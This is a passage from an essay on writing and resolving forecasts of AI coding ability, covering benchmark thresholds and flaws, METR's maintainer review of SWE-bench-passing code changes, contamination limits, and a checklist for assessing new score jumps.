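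The low-elicitation forecast by Pimpale and colleagues is a good example to follow. It specifies the tools, the budget and what happens when the model runs out of context, and the code is public, so anyone with access to a new model could run the test and settle the question. Their high-elicitation forecast suits the frontier question, but because it sets no budget, one team that spent heavily could decide the outcome.

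The threshold needs care too. Pimpale and colleagues chose 90% as an arbitrary sign of strong performance. Epoch AI once estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, which would have left 90% just achievable without solving them. OpenAI's audit then found serious flaws in at least 16% of the tasks, so a question that resolves at 90% on this benchmark now depends partly on whether models have memorised fixes. On a small test, scores also move in large steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's question about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, each of the 15 problems was worth almost 7 points.

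Benchmarks also change before questions resolve. METR has changed its tasks more than once, so a question about its time horizons should name the version or say that the newest one counts. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. If other developers do the same, a question about whether a model will beat the record could resolve as no because nobody published a new score.

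A more careful version of the ARC-AGI-3 question might read: "Will ARC Prize report a score of at least 90% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games by 31 December 2026, using the Standard harness and the April 2026 scoring rule, for a run that cost at most $50,000?" It should also include a rule for resolving the question if ARC Prize stops using that harness.

Some forecasting questions don't depend on benchmark scores. One example is when a developer would rather keep an AI than its human software engineers, a milestone the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder. Such questions tie the forecast to the event people care about, and a score raised by a new scaffold or a leaked test can't settle them by mistake. But people may disagree for months about whether the event has happened.

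### Checks against real work

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined how scores on SWE-bench Verified relate to work that people accept. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and decided whether they would accept them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this correction, acceptance rates still averaged 24 points lower than the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others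 worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

Whether this gap is growing matters for a forecast. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR used only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the projects, scikit-learn, acceptance rates seemed to rise faster than the scores. METR rightly treats these results as weak evidence that acceptance rates are rising more slowly than scores.

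By a rough calculation, that uncertainty can shift a forecast date by months. A straight line through the five models' automated scores rises about 28 points a year. If acceptance rates rise as fast, they will reach a given level about 10 months after the automated scores do. If they rise 9.6 points a year more slowly, they will take about 16 months to reach today's automated score, and the lag will keep growing.

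METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might fix many of the style problems. Part of the gap therefore comes from elicitation, and a better scaffold could close some of it quickly. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may already have closed some of the gap.

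This kind of review can reveal tests that are too lenient, but it is less suited to finding tests that are too strict. OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to developers writing them to check one specific change. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected valid change in only one task. That result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a model can write a bad solution to a task whose tests would also have rejected a good one.

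The review also can't rule out contamination. A model that had memorised the official fix would pass the tests, and the maintainers would probably accept its work, since their project had already accepted the same fix. To test for memorisation, the maintainers would have to review solutions to new problems.

Productivity studies are further removed from the benchmark. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, at a time when the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A high score did not yet mean useful help in that setting. But such a result can't show whether a particular jump came from the model, the scaffold or a leak, because the developers' skill with the tools and the kind of work also affect the outcome.

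### A checklist for a new jump

1. Calculate the sampling error of the difference between the two scores. If the jump is smaller than about two standard errors, wait for more results before changing the forecast.
2. Compare the task versions, scoring rules, numbers of attempts and treatment of cheating. Rescore the old system if they differ.
3. Find a run of the old model in the new scaffold at a similar cost, or pay for one. If that is impossible, work out bounds.
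4. Compare both models on items newer than their training cutoffs, and check what the agents could look up during the test.
5. Compare the new score with the one that the model's other results predict, especially on benchmarks that developers had no reason to target.
6. Look for evidence that people accept the system's work outside the benchmark.
7. Give each remaining explanation a weight and a date, and report the range of dates along with the mean.
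8. Write down which scaffold, budget and task version will settle the forecast, and which new result would change the weights most.
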